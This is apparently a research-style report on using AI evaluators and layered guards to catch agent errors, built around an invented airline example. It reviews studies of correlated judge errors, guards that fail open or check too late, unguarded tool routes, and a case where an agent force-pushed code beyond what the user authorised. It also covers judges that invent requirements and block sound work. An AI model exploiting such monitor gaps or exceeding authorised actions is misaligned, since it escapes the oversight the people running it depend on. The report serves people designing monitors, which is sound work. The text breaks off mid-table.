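Choosing an evaluator from another company seems to help in some tasks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to social science questions. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If an agent is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its evaluator accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. The gain was generally largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model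 checked its own answers. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they checked.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which two model roles propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation. Code checks that the quotation is genuine, and an auditor model judges what it establishes without knowing which side proposed it. On 300 real-world claims, the system's verdicts were correct 77–81% of the time. When every model read the same evidence, using an auditor from another model family made the verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of a single model's judgement. A larger auditor didn't help either.

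The two results may differ because Lu and colleagues' checkers relied only on their own knowledge and reasoning, which vary between model families. When all the models read the same passages, one wrong passage can mislead them all. An airline's evaluator also works from documents, so changing its model family might help less than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. However, Pavlíček and colleagues tested only four open-weight models.

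Adding more judges has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported, contradicted or was neutral towards the second. This is close to what a groundedness check does. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

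effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. People often disagreed about these pairs too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

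*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking product data, in which mixing model families helped. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. The 21 configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

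Evaluators can make the same mistakes even when they are different kinds of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev and the Decider, two decision models from different vendors. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. The cause could be shared training data, unclear criteria, or disagreement among the human raters.

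*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against shared errors being a general problem. In it, models judged whether long agent outputs met specific written criteria. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on records of coding work. That is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all items that either model got wrong, independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7% at these models' error rates. Current models therefore do share mistakes, but on well-specified criteria a second model could catch many of the first one's.

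### Judging a question the evaluator can't answer

An evaluator needs either the right answer or a way to work it out to decide whether an answer is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it has neither. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the test questions, with reference answers, and another 40 maths and reasoning questions came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, human experts marked the 1,200 answers, and five of the models then acted as judges.

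The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the experts when they marked one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
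| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's verdicts were barely better than chance on questions it had got wrong itself, but giving it an expert's reference answer raised agreement to 0.81. A small model with a reference answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one. Reference answers written by GPT-4o and checked by a person worked nearly as well as the experts'.

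These judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of the questions themselves, but they still need a source for an airline's own refund rules.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe the problem mathematically. Suppose a question has k possible answers. The evaluator works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. It therefore accepts a right answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is:

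AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four options, an evaluator that is right 70% of the time accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.8. An evaluator that can only guess is right 25% of the time, and its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. Shared mistakes also lower the AUC. If the evaluator's wrong answers match the agent's 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data, an evaluator that is right 70% of the time accepts 18% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

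Chen and colleagues tested judges that decide whether to keep a change to an agent's written instructions. The judges' scores were no better than chance on research mathematics but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The team recommends having the evaluator answer a sample of the questions itself before deployment, and not using it as a gate if it does no better than guessing. In a trial where judges controlled the decisions, those that failed this test let in harmful changes, while one that passed let in none but rejected some good ones.

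The model also implies that an evaluator that can't answer an open question would reject almost everything, because its own guess would rarely match the answer it was checking. In practice, many evaluators lean towards accepting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a test on maths problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But it also cites a specialised maths model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Figures in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) imply that a judge of answers to legal questions was also strict, accepting about 3% of the answers that human raters considered wrong and rejecting 15% of those they considered right.

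A developer who has measured both rates can at least correct the evaluator's estimate of how often the agent fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimates. In the simplest form of this correction, the true share of good answers is:

(share passed − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

Using the error rates from the maths test, a developer whose evaluator passes 78.8% of answers can estimate that 90% of all the answers are good. This correction makes the developer's statistics more accurate, but it can't identify which of the passed answers are wrong.

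### When the reference is wrong

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning. When they gave judges deliberately altered references, the judges rejected many correct answers and sometimes did worse than with no reference.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same effect in physics marking. Judges given a false solution sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks. They could still rank students' answers fairly well, but that would be of little use to an operator who needs a yes-or-no verdict.

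Judges can also ignore a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct name in a reference with a wrong one and asked models to grade by the new reference. Many didn't, because the new reference conflicted with what they had learned in training, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. A judge may be more likely to defer to a worked physics solution than to a false statement about a well-known fact, although neither paper tests this.

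An evaluator may approve a wrong answer when an operator's rule differs from common practice, even if it is given the page that states the rule. For example, if most of the airline policies in its training data allow bereavement claims after travel but this airline's policy doesn't, the evaluator may approve a draft that says they are allowed. The airline could test for this by collecting its most unusual rules and checking whether the evaluator rejects drafts that state the common version.

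### Can a model correct itself?

Asking the agent to review its own answer takes less work than setting up a separate evaluator. In *Self-Refine* and similar early systems, models criticised and revised their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct themselves on reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

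Later models have learned to check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This suggests that the 2023 result no longer describes how models work while solving a problem, although the phrases don't prove that the checks were useful.

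A further review by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking in newer models, probably because these models had already caught the mistakes they could recognise. Training models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other model families. In Kang and colleagues' airline test, self-review also helped little, with GPT-5.4 completing only two more tasks out of 50.

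New information helps agents correct their mistakes. When Bronder's rule made an agent look up missing evidence, the agent corrected all ten of its wrong claims. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a survey that likewise found correction works when reliable feedback is available. If a developer can add only one step, a search or a tool call is therefore probably better than asking the agent to think again.

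### When is checking easier than doing?

People often argue for evaluators on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In Sudoku, for example, solving a puzzle may take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means confirming that it matches the starting numbers and that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

Better checking could also raise agents' scores considerably. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pools the attempts of all the agents on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so a perfect checker could have reached that score by choosing among the attempts. In 27% of comparisons, standard model judges gave both attempts the same score and so could not choose between them.

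Checking an answer is easier than producing one on some tasks but not others. In Lu and colleagues' tests, checking brought the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school-level mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, because recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. It also saved no work on matrix multiplication, because the models had to repeat the calculation to check it.

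For the same reason, Chen and colleagues exclude from their model cases where the evaluator has written criteria, outside evidence or a quick test, such as whether a physics answer has the right units. Much of an airline evaluator's work falls into these easier cases. For example, checking "up to ten working days" against a payments page takes less effort than finding the page.

Omissions are harder to check because the evaluator has to work out what should have been there. They caused more than half of the stronger models' failures in GuardianAgentBench. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for faults that researchers had inserted into written reasoning. Changing the prompt had little effect on how well the models found contradictions and invented facts, but a large effect on how well they found missing steps.

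| Prompt | Missing steps detected | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Specific request to find omissions | 90% | 50% |

Listing the error types more than doubled detection without adding false alarms. The more specific prompt found slightly more omissions but flagged half of the sound reasoning. For the airline, a criterion such as "the agent must have read the booking before quoting a refund" would give the evaluator a specific omission to look for.

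### Long records of agent work

The record of how an agent reached a one-paragraph answer can run to hundreds of pages. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in 148 such records and asked models to find the same errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%.

Judging whether a run succeeded is simpler, but it can still be difficult. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, and experts reviewed each one for success, side effects and needless repetition. The coded checks in common benchmarks counted too few runs as successful. An agent can complete a task in a way that the check's developer didn't anticipate, which is one reason developers use models as judges even though the models make mistakes.

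Newer models do much better when they are told what to look for. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,458 yes-or-no questions, each about whether an agent's output met one criterion. The research reports averaged about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the coding records about 49,000. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
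|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The best models come close to human accuracy, which considerably weakens the claim that models can't judge long records. The small Qwen model kept up with them on the reports but fell far behind on the coding records. An operator who chooses a cheap evaluator based on its results with short texts could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy on long records. The coding criteria were also of a different kind, so length may not explain the whole drop.

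These results are compatible with *TRAIL* because Peng and colleagues gave the judge a specific criterion, whereas Deshpande and colleagues asked it to find errors that nobody had described. An evaluator may reliably confirm that an agent asked for consent before issuing a refund and still overlook a fault outside its criteria.

Peng and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Sometimes judges accepted partial evidence as enough. In one example, an agent had instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention the rule against revealing them. It refused to reveal a key but mentioned the rule, and the judge passed it for keeping its instructions private. At other times, judges added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, which leads to false blocks.

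Asking a judge about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. With four or five criteria per call, every model tested did worse on the coding records, often by 10 points or more. On the research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped, especially on the coding records, but further votes added little because the judge makes some of the same mistakes every time.

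A stricter prompt is a less dependable remedy. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Another approach, described in *TraceSIR* (2026), is to have one agent condense the record into a structured form before others analyse it. If the first agent drops the step that went wrong, however, the others can't find it.

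### Fluent, long and familiar text

Style can also sway a judge. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an answer's length, tone and position in a comparison all affected the verdict. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test in which researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The researchers chose these texts to fool judges, so the figures aren't ordinary miss rates, but they show that looking like a reasoned answer can be enough to win approval. Stronger judges did better in this comparison, though the review warns that larger models aren't reliably safer.

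Models may also favour text that resembles their own. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially without a reference answer. A reference written by an expert reduced both the errors and the difference. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a more direct test with questions about medical images. Six models each judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them, and tended to accept their own more readily. This held after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. The models could be repeating their mistakes rather than favouring familiar wording, since a model that misread an image when answering may misread it again when judging.

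Many developers try to remove such biases by adding instructions to the judge's prompt. A typical prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the answers and the names of the assistants. Such instructions may not be enough. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which a judge's verdict moved towards an earlier score in its prompt, even when the judge was instructed to disregard that score.

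Hiding the distracting information is safer, which is why their auditor doesn't see the proposing model's conclusion. This is also a reason to hide the agent's reasoning from an evaluator. If the order of the answers or evidence affects the verdict, a developer can vary it. Krumdick and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Pavlíček and colleagues had one model judge each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading.

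Breaking the answer into claims may be a guard's most useful protection against approving wrong answers. When an evaluator has to find a source for "within five working days", the rest of the letter is less likely to sway its verdict.

### Criteria that change as people read

Some wrong answers pass because the criteria don't yet cover everything the operator wants. Suppose the airline's evaluator checks only that every statement has support and that the reply answers the whole question. A reply to a bereaved customer that begins "Great news!" and then explains the refund correctly meets both criteria, so the evaluator approves it. The developer reads the reply, sees the problem and adds a criterion about tone.

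*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and turn them into code or prompts for a judge. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their view of what the criteria should be, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so they could not have written a complete list in advance.

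Stronger judges don't remove this problem, because it comes from the criteria themselves. Peng and colleagues started from criteria that other researchers had already checked, but still removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. They revised their instructions to the annotators after a pilot round. Two groups then labelled the whole benchmark independently and agreed on 90.4% of the items. A pilot can therefore settle many disagreements early, but the 90.4% excludes the vaguest criteria, which an operator may not be able to drop.

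Each change to the criteria also makes some of the old labels wrong. If the airline marked the "Great news!" reply as good last month, an evaluator that now rejects it will be scored as making a false block, and one that approves it will be scored as correct. The developer has to relabel the affected examples before using them to measure the evaluator or choose a cut-off.

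## How many errors remain when several guards are combined?

Any single guard misses some errors, so developers often combine several, hoping that each catches what the others miss. In an invented example, the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 300 (3%) are bad, meaning that they would end in an off-topic or wrong reply if nothing stopped them. Guard A catches 240 of the bad requests (a recall of 80%) and misses 60. It also wrongly blocks 194 of the 9,700 good requests (2%), so only 55% of its blocks (240 of 434) are correct.

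The airline then adds guard B, which has the same error rates as A, and blocks a request if either guard flags it. If B's errors are independent of A's, B catches 80% of the 60 bad requests that A missed, and 12 get through. But B may miss many of the same requests as A, especially if both are language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. If B catches only 30% of what A missed, 42 get through. B's recall over all 300 bad requests can be 80% in both cases, so the airline can't tell which result to expect by testing B alone.

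False blocks rise either way. B wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,506 good requests that A passed, which adds 190 and brings the total to about 384. The total would be lower if A and B tended to block the same good requests.

For any number of guards, the share of bad requests that get past all of them is:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses) × P(C misses | A and B miss) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". With independent errors, A and B together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the 300 bad requests. With overlapping errors they miss 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The share of good requests that at least one guard blocks is:

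P(false block) = 1 − P(A passes) × P(B passes | A passes) × …

For two guards that each pass 98% of good requests independently, this is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives another formula for two guards, where a and b are their separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The product a × b is the share of bad requests that both guards would miss if their errors were independent, and the remaining misses come from overlap between their errors. The 42 misses in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.63. Guard B still stops 18 bad requests that A let through, but an airline that assumed independence would have expected it to stop 48.

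### How much real guards overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. The guards were a set of 174 coded text patterns and several language models acting as judges.

| Guards | Actions missed (of 560) | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59 | – |
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku | 29 | about 6 |
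| Claude Opus and coded rules | 7 | about 8 |

On their own, the coded rules missed 75 actions and Haiku missed 59. The rules still worked much better than Haiku when combined with Opus, because they missed different actions than Opus did.

The rules had an advantage because developers had tuned them on some of the test actions and added rules after seeing others. They missed 46 of 87 actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud services. A guard that misses half of all bad actions will catch only about half of those that another guard misses, even if their errors are independent.

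Yang also converts each result into a number of independent guards:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one guard)

A combination of guards is equivalent to n independent guards, where n is the logarithm of their joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. If guards A and B each miss 20% of bad requests and both miss 14%, n is ln 0.14 / ln 0.20, or 1.2. In Yang's tests, n was 1.2 to 1.4 for two judges, 1.65 for four judges, and 1.9 to 2.1 for one judge plus the coded rules. Where the records of which model had answered were reliable, the misses of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company. Part of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for any judge, and Yang's estimates of that part ranged from 32% to 62%.

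Improving one guard doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A developer considering another guard should therefore test it on the errors that get past the existing ones.

In these n values and miss rates, an action counts as missed if a guard refers it to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 9.8% by this count but would be 1.4% if referrals counted as catches. The higher figure applies to an operator with nobody available to review referrals.

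A human reviewer may also catch fewer additional errors than expected. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has a model approve or block the agent's actions in place of the user. In a test reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 that auto mode allowed, the testers rejected 6 (5%), so using both would have reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed from 116 to 110.

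The testers became less careful as they went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A reviewer who sees a few important decisions a day would probably do better.

### Blocking only when both guards object

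A developer can also require both guards to object before blocking anything. This reverses the trade-off, as the invented example shows.

| Arrangement | Bad requests missed (of 300) | Good requests blocked (of 9,700) | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A alone | 60 | 194 | 55% |
| Either can block, independent misses | 12 | 384 | 43% |
| Either can block, overlapping misses | 42 | 384 | 40% |
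| Both must object, independent misses | 108 | 4 | 98% |
| Both must object, overlapping misses | 78 | 4 | 98% |

When both guards must flag a request to block it, overlap between their misses is an advantage, because they then flag more of the same bad requests. The very low number of false blocks depends on the guards making independent mistakes about good requests, and would be higher if they tended to flag the same ones.

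Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage guard. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it gives a verdict. Running this slower stage only on flagged actions saves money. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the miss rate on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised rose from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions.

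### When bad requests are rare

A guard's precision depends on three numbers, which a simple ratio connects:

right blocks / false blocks = (bad requests / good requests) × (recall / false block rate)

For guard A, this ratio is (300/9,700) × (80/2), or about 1.24 correct blocks for each false one. The ratio falls as bad requests become rarer, and reducing false blocks can raise it far more than improving recall can. Even with perfect recall, only 61% of guard A's blocks would be correct. Lowering its false block rate to about 0.27% would bring that share to 90% with no change in recall.

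*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for faulty citations in papers. If 2% of citations were faulty, only about 16% of the best independent checker's alarms would be correct. *HALLMARK* concludes that the false positive rate largely determines whether a checker is usable, because a person has to review everything it flags.

### Small rates over many steps

A long task gives a guard many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly blocks a good step with probability f, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n steps is:

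1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a guard has a 0.5% chance of wrongly blocking each step, and every block ends the run, it would stop about 9.5% of good 20-step runs (1 − 0.995²⁰) and 39% of good 100-step runs. This assumes that false blocks occur independently. If they cluster in the same runs, fewer runs would be affected.

Missed errors also accumulate over the steps of a run. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each of 20 steps. Without a guard, about 18% of runs contain at least one such mistake. A guard with 80% recall cuts the chance of an uncaught mistake to 0.2% per step, but about 4% of runs still contain at least one uncaught mistake.

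At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions would include a false block. To limit the disruption, Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block, with the reason for it and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the run ends. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, but this figure covers both correct and false blocks.

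A cut-off that works well for single steps may therefore work poorly for whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses this with sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method for evidence that arrives piece by piece. It uses a judge's score for each step to limit the probability of flagging a successful run as a failure. A developer using it would set the acceptable false-alarm rate per run instead of per step.

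### Steps that no guard checks

The figures so far hold only if every request passes through every guard. If a tenth of the bad requests in the invented example took a route with no guard, 30 would go unchecked. Guards A and B, if independent, would miss about 11 of the other 270, so about 41 would get through instead of 12. That is close to the 42 that got through when the guards' misses overlapped.

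Toolkits can leave such gaps where they are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, tool guards cover functions that the developer has written. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. They also don't run when one agent hands a conversation to another, and a developer can't attach them directly to an agent that serves as a tool, according to another version of the page.

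If the airline's agent issues refunds by operating an old booking system through its screen, a guard on the refund function never runs. The airline would have to put the rule in the booking system or require a person to approve refunds.

Other products differ in what they check by default. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* describes a plugin that checks only a model's input unless the developer turns on output checks. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers checks on input, tool calls, tool responses and output, but the two tool checks are still in preview. These products mainly look for harmful content, so they might not catch a wrong refund date even with every check turned on.

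Some gaps are deliberate. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project. Anthropic reasons that users can review these edits in the project's version history, and skipping the check avoids delaying routine work. The airline could likewise skip the check on a draft reply if a staff member reads it before it goes out, but not on a refund, which is harder to undo.

### Verdicts that arrive too late

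A guard can correctly reject a request too late to prevent harm. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, an input gate runs alongside the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the gate rejects a request. If one of those tools issued a refund, stopping the agent won't reverse it. The developer can avoid making every request wait for the gate by letting the agent look up bookings during the check, but holding any tool that changes something until the check finishes.

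Output gates have a similar problem when a product streams its answers, showing the text as the model writes it. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, streaming with output checks is off by default. If a developer turns it on, the standard setting sends each chunk of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A short reply promising a bereavement refund would fit in one chunk, so the customer could read the whole promise before the gate rejected it.

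The developer can instead check each chunk before showing it, so that the user never sees blocked text, but this delays every chunk. Checking in chunks also limits what the gate can assess. In NVIDIA's standard setting, the gate receives only the new chunk and the last 50 tokens of the previous one. An evaluator can't assess whether a reply answers the customer's whole question until the reply is complete.

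Defaults vary here as well. Amazon's Bedrock service holds back each chunk until the scan finishes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). A faster mode sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that follow a detected problem, but it can't mask sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's separate Guardrails library waits for all checks unless the developer turns on streaming, which may let forbidden text appear briefly. For short answers about refunds, the airline would lose little by waiting for the full reply and checking it once.

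### When a guard breaks

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guard can't run, for example because the developer has mistyped a model's name, the library returns the same result as for an acceptable item. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this setting "fail-safe", which a developer could easily take to mean the opposite. A strict setting raises an error instead.

Two guards in one program can fail in opposite ways. In OpenAI's 2023 sample code about cats and dogs, the topic gate lets a request through if its model's reply has unexpected wording. The output gate converts its model's reply to a number, so a reply such as "Score: 2" crashes the program and the customer gets no answer.

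Which setting costs less depends on when the guard breaks. The table applies two patterns of failure to guard A.

| When guard A breaks | Setting | Bad requests missed | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 1% of all requests, at random | Fail-open | 62 | 192 |
| On 1% of all requests, at random | Fail-closed | 59 | 289 |
| On 16% of bad requests and 0.1% of good ones | Fail-open | 98 | 194 |
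| On 16% of bad requests and 0.1% of good ones | Fail-closed | 50 | 204 |

If the guard breaks at random, failing closed stops 3 more bad requests but blocks 97 more good ones, which is hard to justify unless missing a bad request would be very harmful. If the guard breaks mainly on bad requests, failing closed stops 48 more of them and blocks only about 10 more good ones.

The 16% and 0.1% come from measurements in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026), which studied an agent that builds interactive content from users' descriptions. Some checks test a build by loading it in a browser, but the software skips them on builds it classifies as unsafe to test. It skipped them on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, and recorded every skipped check as a pass. A check that needs a running build can therefore catch at most about 84% of broken builds in this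 system.

The figures come from one product, and Xu's four samples may overlap, but the cause could easily apply elsewhere. A very long or garbled answer is more likely than a normal one to make an evaluator time out. Xu recommends recording whether each check found a fault, ran without finding one, or didn't run. Before choosing a setting, the airline could then see whether its guards break mostly on bad requests. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) also advises developers to simulate an outage before launch and confirm that the agent stops safely and logs the failure.

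### Where errors passed in two deployed products

Users of the agent in Xu's study sometimes received a blank or single-colour screen, even though the developers had built a detector for this. People reviewed screenshots of 239 builds and labelled 90 as blank, but the detector flagged none of those 90. It compares the colours at a few points on the screen and flags the screen only if they are all nearly the same.

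Blank builds were darker on average, but changing the brightness cut-off wouldn't have fixed this. Even the best cut-off would have caught 84% of the blank builds while flagging 66% of the acceptable ones, so the detector needs to measure something other than brightness. A separate model also judges screenshots of each build and may have caught some of the blank ones, but Xu doesn't report how many reached users.

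The product's list of checks made it look better protected than it was. Of the 13 checks that Xu examined, only two clearly fired more often on broken builds than on acceptable ones. Three never fired, and three fired on at least 96% of each kind. Even the best check caught only 27% of broken builds and flagged 5% of acceptable ones. If one build in ten were broken, that check would flag about 27 broken builds and 43 acceptable ones per 1,000 builds.

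In Claude Code, the errors got through at the tool-call gate. When Anthropic ran auto mode on the 52 recorded actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the gate allowed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate's model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the gate's model treated the request as permission.

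Anthropic tried changing the gate's prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The airline's agent could make the same mistake if a customer wrote "please sort out my booking" and the agent proposed to cancel the flight. An evaluator might accept that message as consent to the cancellation, whereas a click on a confirmation button would leave little to interpret.

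## How much engineering time do guards take?

No published figures seem to exist for the hours developers spend on guards alone. The closest evidence comes from surveys and company accounts that cover all the work of evaluating an LLM product and making it reliable, including tests before release. It suggests a first version can take weeks and a dependable one months. Most of the time seems to go into deciding what counts as an error, finding examples and adjusting the system, rather than writing the guard's code.

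Researchers have studied methods more than the work of using them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. It found that controlled tests were common, but evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation was more limited.

### LinkedIn's five months

LinkedIn's 2024 account of building AI features for job search and related content is one of the few that include a timeline. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*, the team reached about 80% of its target in the first month and needed four more months to reach 95%. Each of the last 15 percentage points took about eight days on average, roughly 20 times as long as each of the first 80.

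The percentages describe how close the product came to the experience the team wanted, not how accurate it was. Converting them into working hours would require knowing the team's size.

Juan Bottaro, an engineer on the project, told CIO Dive that most of the effort went into tuning the product rather than building it. The evaluation criteria kept growing because a good answer was hard to define. For example, an early prototype told users they were a poor fit for a job and offered no help. LinkedIn considered this a bad answer even when it was correct.

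*ai engineering pitfalls* (2025) uses LinkedIn's experience to warn about early success, which led the team to badly underestimate the remaining work, especially the work of reducing invented facts. A team starting today would have much better models and might reach both stages sooner, but it would still have to decide what a good answer is.

### Agreeing on the rules

That decision can take a lot of discussion. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on language model products, at organisations from tiny start-ups to large companies. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what they wanted from an evaluation, and 13 had trouble defining what to measure.

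One of them called a meeting and found that the designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. The group chose groundedness, partly because the product managers understood it and partly because it drew the fewest objections. The choice may be sensible, but those reasons don't show that unsupported statements were the product's biggest problem.

Well-written rules can make a large difference. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares guards on 2,000 messages, about half of which a guard should block. Some guards used written lists of what users may or may not ask a particular agent to do.

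| Guard | Bad messages missed (of 996) | Good messages blocked (of 1,004) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic guard | 249 | 37 |
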